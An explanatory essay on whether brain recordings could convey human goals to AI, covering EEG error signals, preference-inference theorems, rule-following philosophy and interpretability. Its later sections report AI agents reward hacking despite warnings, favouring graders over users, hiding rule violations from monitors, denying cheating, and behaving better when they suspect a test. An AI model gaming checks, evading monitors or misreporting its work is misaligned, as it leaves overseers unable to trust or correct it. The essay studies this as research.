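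Training an AI tolerates decoder errors much better than correcting a single action does. Suppose the 80% decoder gives a plain yes or no, so that $p_t$ is always 1 or 0. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, actions the person sees as errors get an average reward of $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ before weighting, and good actions get $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. The AI can learn from this difference even though most individual alarms are false, provided it has enough attempts for the noise to average out. The simulated arm trained for 250,000 time steps, but the manager's AI can't remove patients from the list thousands of times to learn whether the manager objects.

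For a single decision, then, an average improvement is a poor guide. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning* makes this point by calculating the benefit of EEG for each case separately. If $p_{\text{b}}$ is the robot's prediction without EEG and $p_{\text{f}}$ its prediction with EEG, the gain for case $i$ is

$$G_{\text{s},i} = \ell(p_{\text{b},i}) - \ell(p_{\text{f},i}),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth. The average gain can be positive while many individual gains are negative. A sensible system would therefore learn when to use the brain signal and when to ignore it.

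### Adding brain signals to people's ratings

Since training tolerates noise, it may be the best place for brain signals. Donoso proposes adding them to the standard method for making chatbots behave as people want, in which people rate answers and the chatbot learns to produce answers that would score well. He calls his version reinforcement learning from human brain. For each request $x$, the chatbot would learn to give answers $y$ with a high average score, where

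$$\text{score}(x,y) = h(x,y) + \alpha\, b(x,y) - \beta\, d(x,y),$$

$$d(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

The first term, $h$, is a model's prediction of how people would rate the answer. The second, $b$, is a number taken from brain activity related to value, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The last term, $d$, compares how likely the chatbot in training ($\pi_{\text{new}}$) and an earlier version of it ($\pi_{\text{old}}$) are to give that answer. This term, weighted by $\beta$, discourages the chatbot from drifting too far from the earlier version as training increases its reward.

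During training, the chatbot produces far more answers than anyone could read in a scanner. Donoso therefore suggests training another model on a limited set of recordings to predict $b$ for the remaining answers. Most of the "brain" feedback would then be a model's prediction of how a brain would have reacted. The existing method has the same weakness, because $h$ is also a model's prediction, but brain recordings are noisier and scarcer than ratings.

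The new term matters most when it disagrees with the rating. Suppose a person reads a frank answer about a relative's illness, finds it upsetting, and gives it full marks because it is accurate and kind. The brain signal might still be low, and adding it to the reward would then teach the chatbot to soften the truth, even though the person had judged that it shouldn't. A large $\alpha$ lets involuntary reactions override considered judgements and gives the AI more incentive to influence the brain signal.

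Some of Donoso's other suggestions avoid this problem. Trainers could use signals of confidence to weight each rating, so that a hesitant one counts for less. They could use signals of surprise to find answers that deserve a closer look. People would still decide what is good, and the brain data would help trainers use those decisions better.

He also suggests starting by giving EEG caps to the people who already rate answers, which should add little to the cost. An fMRI scanner would capture more of the brain's value system, but it would be expensive and uncomfortable. Eye tracking could show which part of an answer the person was reading when their brain reacted.

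Donoso's framework is theoretical, and he expects it to need dedicated experiments before anyone could use it on large models. The closest tested work is on robots that learn from EEG signals of reward and error, which goes back to at least 2010. He also cites a 2026 experiment that used EEG to align generated images with people's preferences, which he regards as possible early evidence.

Even if the method worked, it would end before the hospital manager first used the AI, so the AI could not use it to detect when this manager was unhappy. Neural Value Alignment is meant to make that possible.

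### Noticing without commanding

A person can notice something without asking for anything. The manager may frown at a name on the list because it belongs to a former neighbour. A system that treated such reactions as instructions would keep doing things nobody had asked for. Interface designers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold whether he meant to or not.

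Elon Musk said that, in direct transfer, people would have to will a thought across. That requirement wouldn't work for correction, because a reaction is useful precisely when it comes without effort. It would be better to limit what a reaction can do. An alarm could make the AI pause before an irreversible step, or ask "Should I leave these patients on the list?" A false alarm would then take up a few seconds of the manager's time. At the error rates in the example above, about two in three questions would be unnecessary, which would be irritating for small changes to the timetable but acceptable before deleting 400 records.

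But once the AI asks, the manager answers in words, so the brain signal has only determined when to ask. The AI could also have decided that from its own uncertainty, or from a rule to always check before deleting anything. Brain data adds something if it reveals problems that the AI didn't suspect.

Correction by brain signal also has to compete with a button marked "wrong", which takes an instant to press and leaves little doubt about what the person meant. Kim argues that buttons and ratings interrupt people's work and tire them. This is a fair objection when a robot makes several movements a second, but a weaker one when an AI makes one important decision an hour. Donoso cites a useful test, under which brain data is worth collecting if it takes fewer resources to collect than behavioural data, or if behaviour can't reveal the information at all. ErrPs could meet the first condition in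 fast tasks and the second for people who can't speak or move.

### Errors that nobody notices

An error response depends on someone noticing the error. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, examined what happens when people miss one. They showed 27 people pictures, each followed by an AI-written sentence about it. Half the 120 sentences contained a hallucination, a plausible but false detail. The words appeared one at a time, for three-quarters of a second each, and the participants then pressed a key to show whether the sentence matched the picture. They were right 84% of the time.

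The researchers then tested whether decoders could use the EEG to distinguish different kinds of words and sentences. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a decoder scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ranges below cover three types of decoder, each tested both on people whose data it had trained on and on new people.

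| What the decoder had to distinguish | Single words | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed errors from accurate text | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed errors from accurate text | 0.49–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Noticed errors from missed errors | 0.46–0.55 | 0.47–0.51 |

The decoders did very well on errors that people noticed, but little better than guessing on errors they missed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that EEG is a reliable guide to hallucinations only when the person recognises them. If so, the brain signal would mostly repeat what participants had reported by pressing a key.

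The table's last row complicates this conclusion, because the decoders could not easily tell missed errors from noticed ones. If missed errors look just like accurate text in the EEG, this should have been easy, since noticed errors stand out clearly from accurate text. A likely explanation is that each person missed only about seven errors, which gave the decoders too few to learn from, so the poor results for missed errors may partly reflect a shortage of data.

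Averaged brain responses give better evidence for the conclusion. Noticed errors produced stronger responses than accurate words at several points between about 50 and 750 milliseconds after the word appeared. Responses to missed errors didn't differ significantly from responses to accurate words at any point. With 27 people, the study could probably have detected a medium or large difference, but not necessarily a small one. Zhu and colleagues speculate that people who miss an error may still register the conflict unconsciously, because responses to missed and noticed errors didn't differ significantly about 400 milliseconds after the word appeared. This is weak support, because the same was true of missed errors and accurate words.

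The participants also had no task other than looking for errors, so a manager who glances at the AI's progress between meetings will miss more errors than they did.

Training might help people notice more errors. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors*, participants steered a cursor with a joystick while a BCI decoded a brain wave linked to awareness of errors. Feedback from the BCI made them better at noticing very small errors, and they improved faster than with ordinary training. This is encouraging for surgeons or pilots, whose errors are visible. It would do less for a manager who cannot see the error. For example, if an AI moved patients who live far from the hospital to the back of the queue without saying so, the manager would see only a shorter list and be pleased with it.

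Under Kim and colleagues' formula, that reaction would do active harm by rewarding the AI for the plan. The decoder would output a low probability of error, so $0.5 - p_t$ would be positive. A designer could remove this reward and penalize only detected errors, but the AI would still have no reason to change the queue.

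## The case that interpretation is moved, not removed

A wince from the hospital manager could mean that the AI has the wrong goal, or just that two surgeons are leaving. A fuller brain recording would give the AI more information, but the AI would still have to work out what the brain activity meant. Some critics of direct transfer think this is true of any recording, however good. They see brain data as just more evidence about what a person wants, like words and actions.

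Support for this view comes from a theorem about inferring preferences, an old philosophical argument about what thoughts refer to, and researchers' experience with artificial networks, where they can already read every internal signal.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches what a person does and infers the reward function behind it. Most versions assume the person chooses well apart from random slips. People also make systematic mistakes, so the AI has to infer both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two.

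Take a woman who can have tea or coffee at breakfast and always has tea. An AI has watched her for years and predicts her choice perfectly. Write $\pi$ for her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, and $R$ for her reward function. Her planner, $p$, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair $(p, R)$, and it fits if $p(R) = \pi$. All three of these fit:

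| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What a helpful AI would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational, dislikes tea | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same three explanations for any behaviour. Watching the woman for longer wouldn't help, because all three will always predict the same breakfasts. Many other explanations fit too, because an indifferent planner ignores the reward function and would match her behaviour even if she loved coffee.

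The AI can't play safe either. Its regret is the gap between the best outcome available to her and the outcome it achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ the AI might follow:

$$\max_{R} \text{Reg}(\pi_{\text{AI}}, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits everything it has seen makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

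Most people would say at once that the woman likes tea, and might defend this as the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Write $-p$ for a planner that flips the sign of every reward and then does whatever $p$ does. The two minus signs in $(-p, -R)$ cancel, so it produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and

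$$K(-p, -R) \leq K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any programming language that nobody has rigged for the purpose. Every sensible account of a person's values therefore has a rival that is about as short and has the values upside down.

With real people, the simplest account may be the wrong one. A sensible account of someone has to include their biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account on which people want whatever they do needs none of this detail, so an AI that favoured short explanations might conclude that the manager had wanted to make every mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such degenerate accounts are close to the shortest possible. They also argued that sensible accounts are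 longer, but left this as a conjecture.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. No amount of observation supplies these assumptions, so an AI needs to get them elsewhere before it can infer what anyone wants.

### Looking inside

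The theorem is about behaviour, so a natural next step is to look inside the woman's head. In a later post, Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access shows what the agent does in each situation, and white-box access also shows the steps of its algorithm. Structured white-box access adds labels showing which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. A commenter compared plain white-box access to reading a program with every name replaced by a random string.

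Even a perfect brain recording would come without labels, but it could rule out most of the mechanisms that might produce the same behaviour. If the woman's brain never registered the coffee, for example, she was probably following a habit rather than comparing drinks. Armstrong also thinks simplicity is a good way to choose between mechanisms at this stage.

It stops working when the AI has to add the labels. Suppose neuroscientists find that one group of cells, A, is more active when the woman sees tea than when she sees coffee. Another group, B, makes her reach for whichever drink produced more activity in A. They now know the whole mechanism, but they could label A "liking" and B "choose the best", or A "disliking" and B "choose the worst", and both sets of labels would fit every signal in her brain.

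Preferences might not correspond to any part of the mechanism. One commenter suggested that they could be a function of many parts, $f(a, b, c, d, \ldots)$, which only observers compute. Another replied with the example of a hockey match in which the teams swap ends between periods. Anyone who has separated what a team wants from how it plays can easily predict what happens after the swap. An AI might therefore arrive at the idea of preferences by itself, because the idea helps it predict behavior. Armstrong agreed that this was possible and thought researchers should investigate it.

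More data might not help with this. A reader of Robert Long's 2021 essay on BCIs worried that detailed brain data could encourage an AI to model people physically and rely less on psychological concepts such as wanting. An AI with a complete enough physical model could predict the manager's next sentence without representing the manager as having a goal.

### Where the labels could come from

As a remedy, Armstrong proposes giving the AI some of the assumptions people use to interpret each other, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, or that someone who is red in the face and shouting is probably angry. He hopes that a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI to sort what it finds in a brain into plausible preferences, beliefs and biases. He also describes a pessimistic scenario in which these are so tangled that even a long list of examples wouldn't be enough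 to separate them.

Human brains share much of their anatomy, so a label that researchers establish in one person is a reasonable first guess about another. People can also say what they feel. Let $q$ be the probability that high activity in group A means liking. Without any labels $q$ is 0.5, and high activity at the sight of tea leaves the AI exactly as unsure as before. Now the woman tastes some chocolate, group A becomes very active, and she says she likes it. If her reports are right 80% of the time, then

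$$q = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Two more foods with the same result would bring $q$ to about 98%. A few unreliable reports are enough if her errors are independent and group A responds to drinks as it does to food.

This answers the tea puzzle well and makes the theorem much less alarming. Once the signal is labelled, the AI can use it to look for liking in cases the woman has never talked about. But the label came from her words, and she could supply it easily because "like" is a familiar word for a familiar feeling. The hospital manager may have no word for the difference between thinking a rule unfair and thinking it fair but unkind. It would then be hard to train a decoder on the manager's reports to separate the two.

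Reports can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that changing the order of survey questions can change the values people report. Psychologists have also persuaded people to change their minds about which choice in an experiment was rational. An AI that trusted the manager's account of which decisions were mistakes might get a different account the following week.

Methods that learn from people's ratings also depend on assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that a designer must assume a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate of what they want. They tested whether people could instead be influenced to express preferences the way the model assumes. A brain decoder might similarly work better for a manager who had learned to think the way its designers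 expected, but needing to learn this would make sending a thought directly less appealing.

Current AI systems have learned many human assumptions from human writing, and any good chatbot would conclude that the woman likes tea. The labelling problem may therefore be largely solvable. But the same assumptions help the AI interpret a typed instruction, so they don't by themselves favour a brain recording.

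### What a thought is about

Knowing that the manager likes something doesn't reveal what the manager likes. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that even God, inspecting our thoughts, "would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of". The manager might picture a grey-haired patient with a stick, which fits a dozen people on the list. The thought is about Mrs Hall because of two facts that the picture doesn't contain, namely that the manager met her on the ward that morning and would answer "Mrs Hall" if asked.

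Saul Kripke developed another of Wittgenstein's worries into a puzzle in 1982. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) tells it, someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different operation, quaddition or "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

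If so, the right answer is 5. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild", but thinks some fact should refute it. Past sums can't refute it, because they fit both operations. The sceptic lets the person consult every fact about their mind and behaviour, which is more than any scanner could provide. The person may remember an instruction such as "count both piles together", but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way as "plus". Kripke argues that mental images, feelings and the simplicity of addition don't refute it either. The sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke presented the argument without endorsing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* explain.

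The hospital manager's version is less exotic. The manager has always treated the longest-waiting patients first, and has never thought about patients who miss appointments. Two rules fit everything the manager has done and thought so far:

- Treat the longest-waiting patients first.
- Treat the longest-waiting patients first, but send anyone who has missed two appointments to the back.

Nobody means quus, so people can safely ignore it. But a sensible manager could adopt either hospital rule, and the AI has to choose one the first time somebody misses a second appointment. This difficulty remains even if Kripke's sceptic is wrong and there is a fact about which rule the manager meant, because the recorded thoughts don't show which one.

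The puzzle is no reason to prefer typing, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the sceptic's arguments work equally well against anything that has content, whether a sentence or a thought. These arguments are reasons to doubt that a recording would already contain an answer for every case, but a recording could still be better evidence of the person's goal than a sentence.

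### What the manager would say

Philosophers who want to answer the sceptic often appeal to dispositions. On the simplest version, people mean addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer with the sum, including for numbers they have never added. The manager's goal would then include whatever the manager would say about missed appointments if asked. An AI with a good enough model of the manager's brain could put the question to the model instead of the manager. This is probably the best hope for using brain data in cases the person hasn't considered. But it would require a model of the connections that produce the manager's answers, which is far more than a recording of the manager's current thoughts.

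Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for anyone to add. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that what someone would say may differ from what they should say. The last two objections apply to the hospital manager, who might forgive missed appointments on a quiet morning and punish them after a twelve-hour shift. A perfect simulation would reproduce both responses, and the AI would have to decide which one expressed the goal.

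*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* abandons standards of correct use and explains meaning as agreement between different speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, as the stability of that speaker's own dispositions. This suggests that the AI could test whether the simulated manager gives the same answer on different days. If the answer kept changing, there would be no settled view to transfer. Checking for agreement with other managers would give the AI an answer more often, but it would disadvantage a manager with unusual views.

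Teleological theories appeal to function. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping blood is why hearts spread. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske used this kind of idea to explain how a mental state can represent something and sometimes get it wrong. *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002) draws on their work and others' to answer Kripke's sceptic with a functional account of dispositions.

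The manager's concern about the list might have the function of getting sick people treated. Striking off names would then be a mistake even if the manager was tempted to do it in a bad moment. Explaining the concern by its function handles such errors better than explaining it by simple dispositions. But the function depends on how the concern arose and what it has done since, and a recording made today doesn't show that. The AI might learn more from the manager's old emails. If missed appointments played no part in that history, the function may not settle what to do about them either.

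### Meaning outside the head

Externalists hold that the content of a thought depends partly on the world around the thinker. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is chemically different. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person there and a person on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts running through their heads, yet each would have meant the local liquid by "water".

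Tyler Burge extended the point to social conventions in 1979. A man tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed a true belief about a different condition, even with his body in the same state.

Two managers with identical brain activity could likewise have different goals. One works in a country whose health ministry counts patients as waiting from the day a family doctor refers them. The other works in a country where the count starts when a surgeon decides to operate. If both want the official waiting list to come down, they want different numbers to fall, and no brain scan could detect that difference in their goals.

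The AI can look up the ministry's definition. Externalism means that some goals can't be read from a brain recording alone, but a practical system could also use documents and databases. The argument is a stronger objection to Musk's idea of sending a concept whole, because part of what makes it that concept was never in the sender's head.

### Networks that researchers can read completely

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether better recordings would make interpretation easy, because they can record every unit in such a network exactly, as often as they like, and change any of them to see what happens.

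In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published a similar test on a computer chip. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles, and studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. The chip has about 3,500 transistors. They recorded all of them while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and then disabled them one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game.

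Each of these transistors performs some small logical step that the other games happen not to need, so calling one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be misleading. Other standard methods also found patterns without revealing how the chip processes information, which its engineers already understood. The comparison with a brain is imperfect, because a brain may survive the loss of one neuron better than a processor survives the loss of a transistor, and three games are a very small set of behaviours. Still, the study is good evidence that complete data and respectable methods can lead to the wrong description.

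*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that several popular techniques produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because the analysis tested a huge number of spots without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations. Someone selling a goal decoder could first run it on recordings of a sleeping manager to check whether it reports a goal anyway.

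Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about fully explaining the large networks they build. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

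Anthropic's team still wants to look inside networks. Lindsey explains that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may miss problems. That makes it more urgent to build monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Such a monitor doesn't have to explain the whole network, which suggests the best reply to the comparison with artificial networks is that people may be able to read useful things from a system without understanding all of it.

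Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer $V$ and a reconstructor $C$. The verbalizer turns a list of numbers $h$, taken from inside the network under study, into a passage of text. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers:

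$$h \;\xrightarrow{\;V\;}\; \text{text} \;\xrightarrow{\;C\;}\; \hat{h}.$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. During checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the text revealed that the model sometimes believed someone was evaluating it but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

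A similar tool for brains might turn the manager's activity into "wants patients treated sooner; dislikes the idea of deleting names", which would be extremely useful. But the training rewards text for letting the reconstructor recover the numbers, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Both of their models also started as copies of the network they were translating, and nobody has a copy of the manager's brain to start from. And because the output is text, the goal would still pass through language, though the decoder would choose the words rather than the manager.

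Another approach compares a network with an earlier version of itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in models before and after further training, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The same comparison could not be made for the manager, because nobody will have a recording of the manager's brain from before the manager began to care about waiting lists.

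Artificial networks may also be easier to read than most researchers have assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern networks have understandable jobs. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. By the most generous measure in a project he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable. The percentages depend on what counts as one job.

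Even if he is right, researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing the network's goal, just as they could know the job of each transistor in the 6502 without knowing what the whole chip is doing. They would still have to work out how the parts combine and what the system would do in situations it hasn't met.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to brains. Although networks are far easier to record, people are easier to label because they have familiar feelings and can answer questions. Investigators probably have words for the manager's goals, but an AI's goals might be unlike anything they have words for.

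### Finding the manager's concepts in the AI's model

Suppose a decoder correctly reports that the manager wants the patients who most need surgery to go first. "Need" is a concept in the manager's model of the world, and the AI has to find something in its own model that matches it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, named this the pointers problem in 2020. He argued that people's values concern things in their own models of the world, including many they can't observe directly, such as how much pain somebody is in.

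Write $Z$ for the things in the manager's model and $U(Z)$ for how good the manager thinks they are. The AI's model contains different things, $W$. To act for the manager, the AI needs a translation $\varphi$ from its model to the manager's, so that it can work out

$$U(\varphi(W)).$$

A brain recording might reveal a lot about $U$ but nothing about $\varphi$. The AI's model might contain pain scores from a questionnaire, visits to the family doctor and predicted survival, but no single variable for need. If the AI used the pain scores to measure need, it could reduce "need" across the hospital by rewording the questionnaire.

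Sometimes a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. The manager may imagine one queue in which every patient has a fair place, when each surgeon keeps a separate list and nobody has ever combined the lists into a single order. The AI would have to decide what the manager would want after learning this, which is another case the manager has never considered. niplav expects translation to become harder as AI systems develop concepts that are more alien to people.

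Armstrong tried to address part of the problem by keeping preferences attached to their context. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his "partial preferences", simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. His procedure would sort and combine them into a single ranking of possible histories of the world. Brain data could help with the context, perhaps by showing whether "the patients" made the person think of faces on a ward or rows in a spreadsheet. Somebody would still have to choose the rules for combining the judgements, and different rules could produce different rankings from the same judgements.

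Words have an advantage over brain signals. An AI that learned from human writing has seen people use "need" in millions of situations, so the word already corresponds, at least roughly, to something in its model. The AI has no such experience with a pattern of activity in the manager's brain, so somebody would have to build that connection from scratch.

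## The case that knowing a goal is not enough

Suppose the decoder works, and the AI's model contains a good match for what the hospital manager means by "need". The AI then has an accurate description of the manager's goal, but the recording can't make the AI pursue that goal. A dishonest salesman may know exactly what a customer wants and use that knowledge to sell them something else.

Critics who make this point distinguish goal specification, which means telling an AI what outcome someone wants, from adoption, which means the AI actually works towards it. Direct transfer would improve only specification. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether brain interfaces could help AI models understand human values, niplav replied that the main difficulty is being able to aim an AI's thinking at anything at all, rather than understanding.

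### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger gave the argument its best-known slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", in 2013. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who thought that a very intelligent AI could not badly misread an instruction. Loosemore argued that an AI would be too confused about the world to become powerful if it couldn't tell the difference between making people happy and putting them all on a dopamine drip. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know the difference, but argued that this knowledge would be part of its model of the world, while its actions would depend on the goal its programmers had given it.

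Bensinger argued that telling an AI to do whatever people really mean would not solve the problem, because programmers have to build this goal into an early version of the AI, before it can understand the instruction. They therefore have to supply their own criteria for what people mean, and if one of these is slightly wrong, the AI will pursue the faulty version. Later it may understand the mistake better than they do and still have no reason to correct it. A brain recording could replace some of the criteria, but the programmers would still have to make the AI pursue whatever the recording described.

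Part of this argument is out of date. Bensinger had in mind programmers who write a goal by hand for an AI that can't yet understand them. Developers now train models on human writing first, so a model understands "treat patients sooner" before anyone trains it to run a hospital's appointments. However, developers still can't write the goal into the model. They reward good behaviour, and training strengthens whatever in the network produced that behaviour.

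A correctly stated objective can therefore still produce a system that pursues something else. Suppose a developer trains the hospital's AI in a simulation and rewards it for treating patients, exactly as the manager would want. If simulated patients leave the list only after an operation, an AI that aims for a short list gets the same reward as one that aims for treatment, so training doesn't favor either one. The two behave differently only in the real hospital, where the AI can also shorten the list by deleting names.

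A 2018 study of chest X-rays, cited in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), gives a similar example. Researchers trained a network to recognise pneumonia, but it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The network only partly resembles Bensinger's genie, though, because it had no knowledge of what its designers wanted.

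### Shortcuts that models recognise

Better evidence comes from models that can describe the intended task and still cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported how often this happened when it added different requests to a prompt. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
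|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| This will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5, so METR may have run each version only about 20 times. If so, the differences between the rows could easily be due to chance. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

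Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built tasks in which cheating was optional. In one, an AI agent had to predict a number $y$ for each row of a table from 50 measurements, $x$. Each row also carried a label for its source, such as a particular user or device, $e$. The number followed the rule

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

An honest agent can learn $\beta$, the effect of the measurements. An agent can also recover the offset $b_e$, which is unrelated to the measurements, by averaging the known answers for the same source. Using this offset gives an excellent score on the public test, which has the same sources as the training data, but fails on a hidden test with new sources.

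Across seven agents and three tasks, 57% of runs involved reward hacking. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%. Most of that drop came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, while the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose slightly after the warning.

Prasad and colleagues then used an AI judge to look for signs that the agents had noticed what they were doing. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in at least 88% of the cheating runs. But an agent can notice a shortcut without knowing that the user would object to it. DeepSeek's model often described the shortcut as a successful strategy, and without the warning the agents had only been told to raise the public score. The runs with the warning are therefore better evidence for Bensinger's claim. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), some models playing games acknowledged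 the rules and dismissed the legitimate options in their written reasoning, then broke the rules, often repeatedly.

Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that comes closest to separating knowing a goal from adopting it. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. A brain recording would have given o3 a more accurate belief about what the user wanted, but o3 was already setting such beliefs aside when they conflicted with the grader.

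Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might produce this. Suppose the AI earns $r_h$ for finishing a task honestly and $r_v$ for finishing it by breaking a safety rule. A monitor catches violations with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $c$. Breaking the rule then pays, on average, whenever

$$r_v - qc > r_h.$$

Say the hospital's AI gets a reward of 6 for booking extra operations and 10 for emptying the list by deleting names, with a penalty of 10 if the monitor notices. If the monitor catches half the deletions, deleting is worth 5 on average, which is less than the reward for booking operations. If the AI learns to hide its deletions and the monitor catches only 30%, deleting is worth 7. The formula doesn't include how well the AI understands the manager. Baum argues that this kind of training can make a model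 treat a safety rule as an obstacle, when it should treat the rule as evidence of what people want.

### The newest models

Some models released in late 2026 cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety start-up Gray Swan published in December, measures how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

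These rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt also mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same addition barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and tried only one change to the prompt because such tests are expensive. But if the effect is real, taking few shortcuts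 on an obvious test doesn't show how the model behaves in a hospital. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

### Why a closer connection might not help

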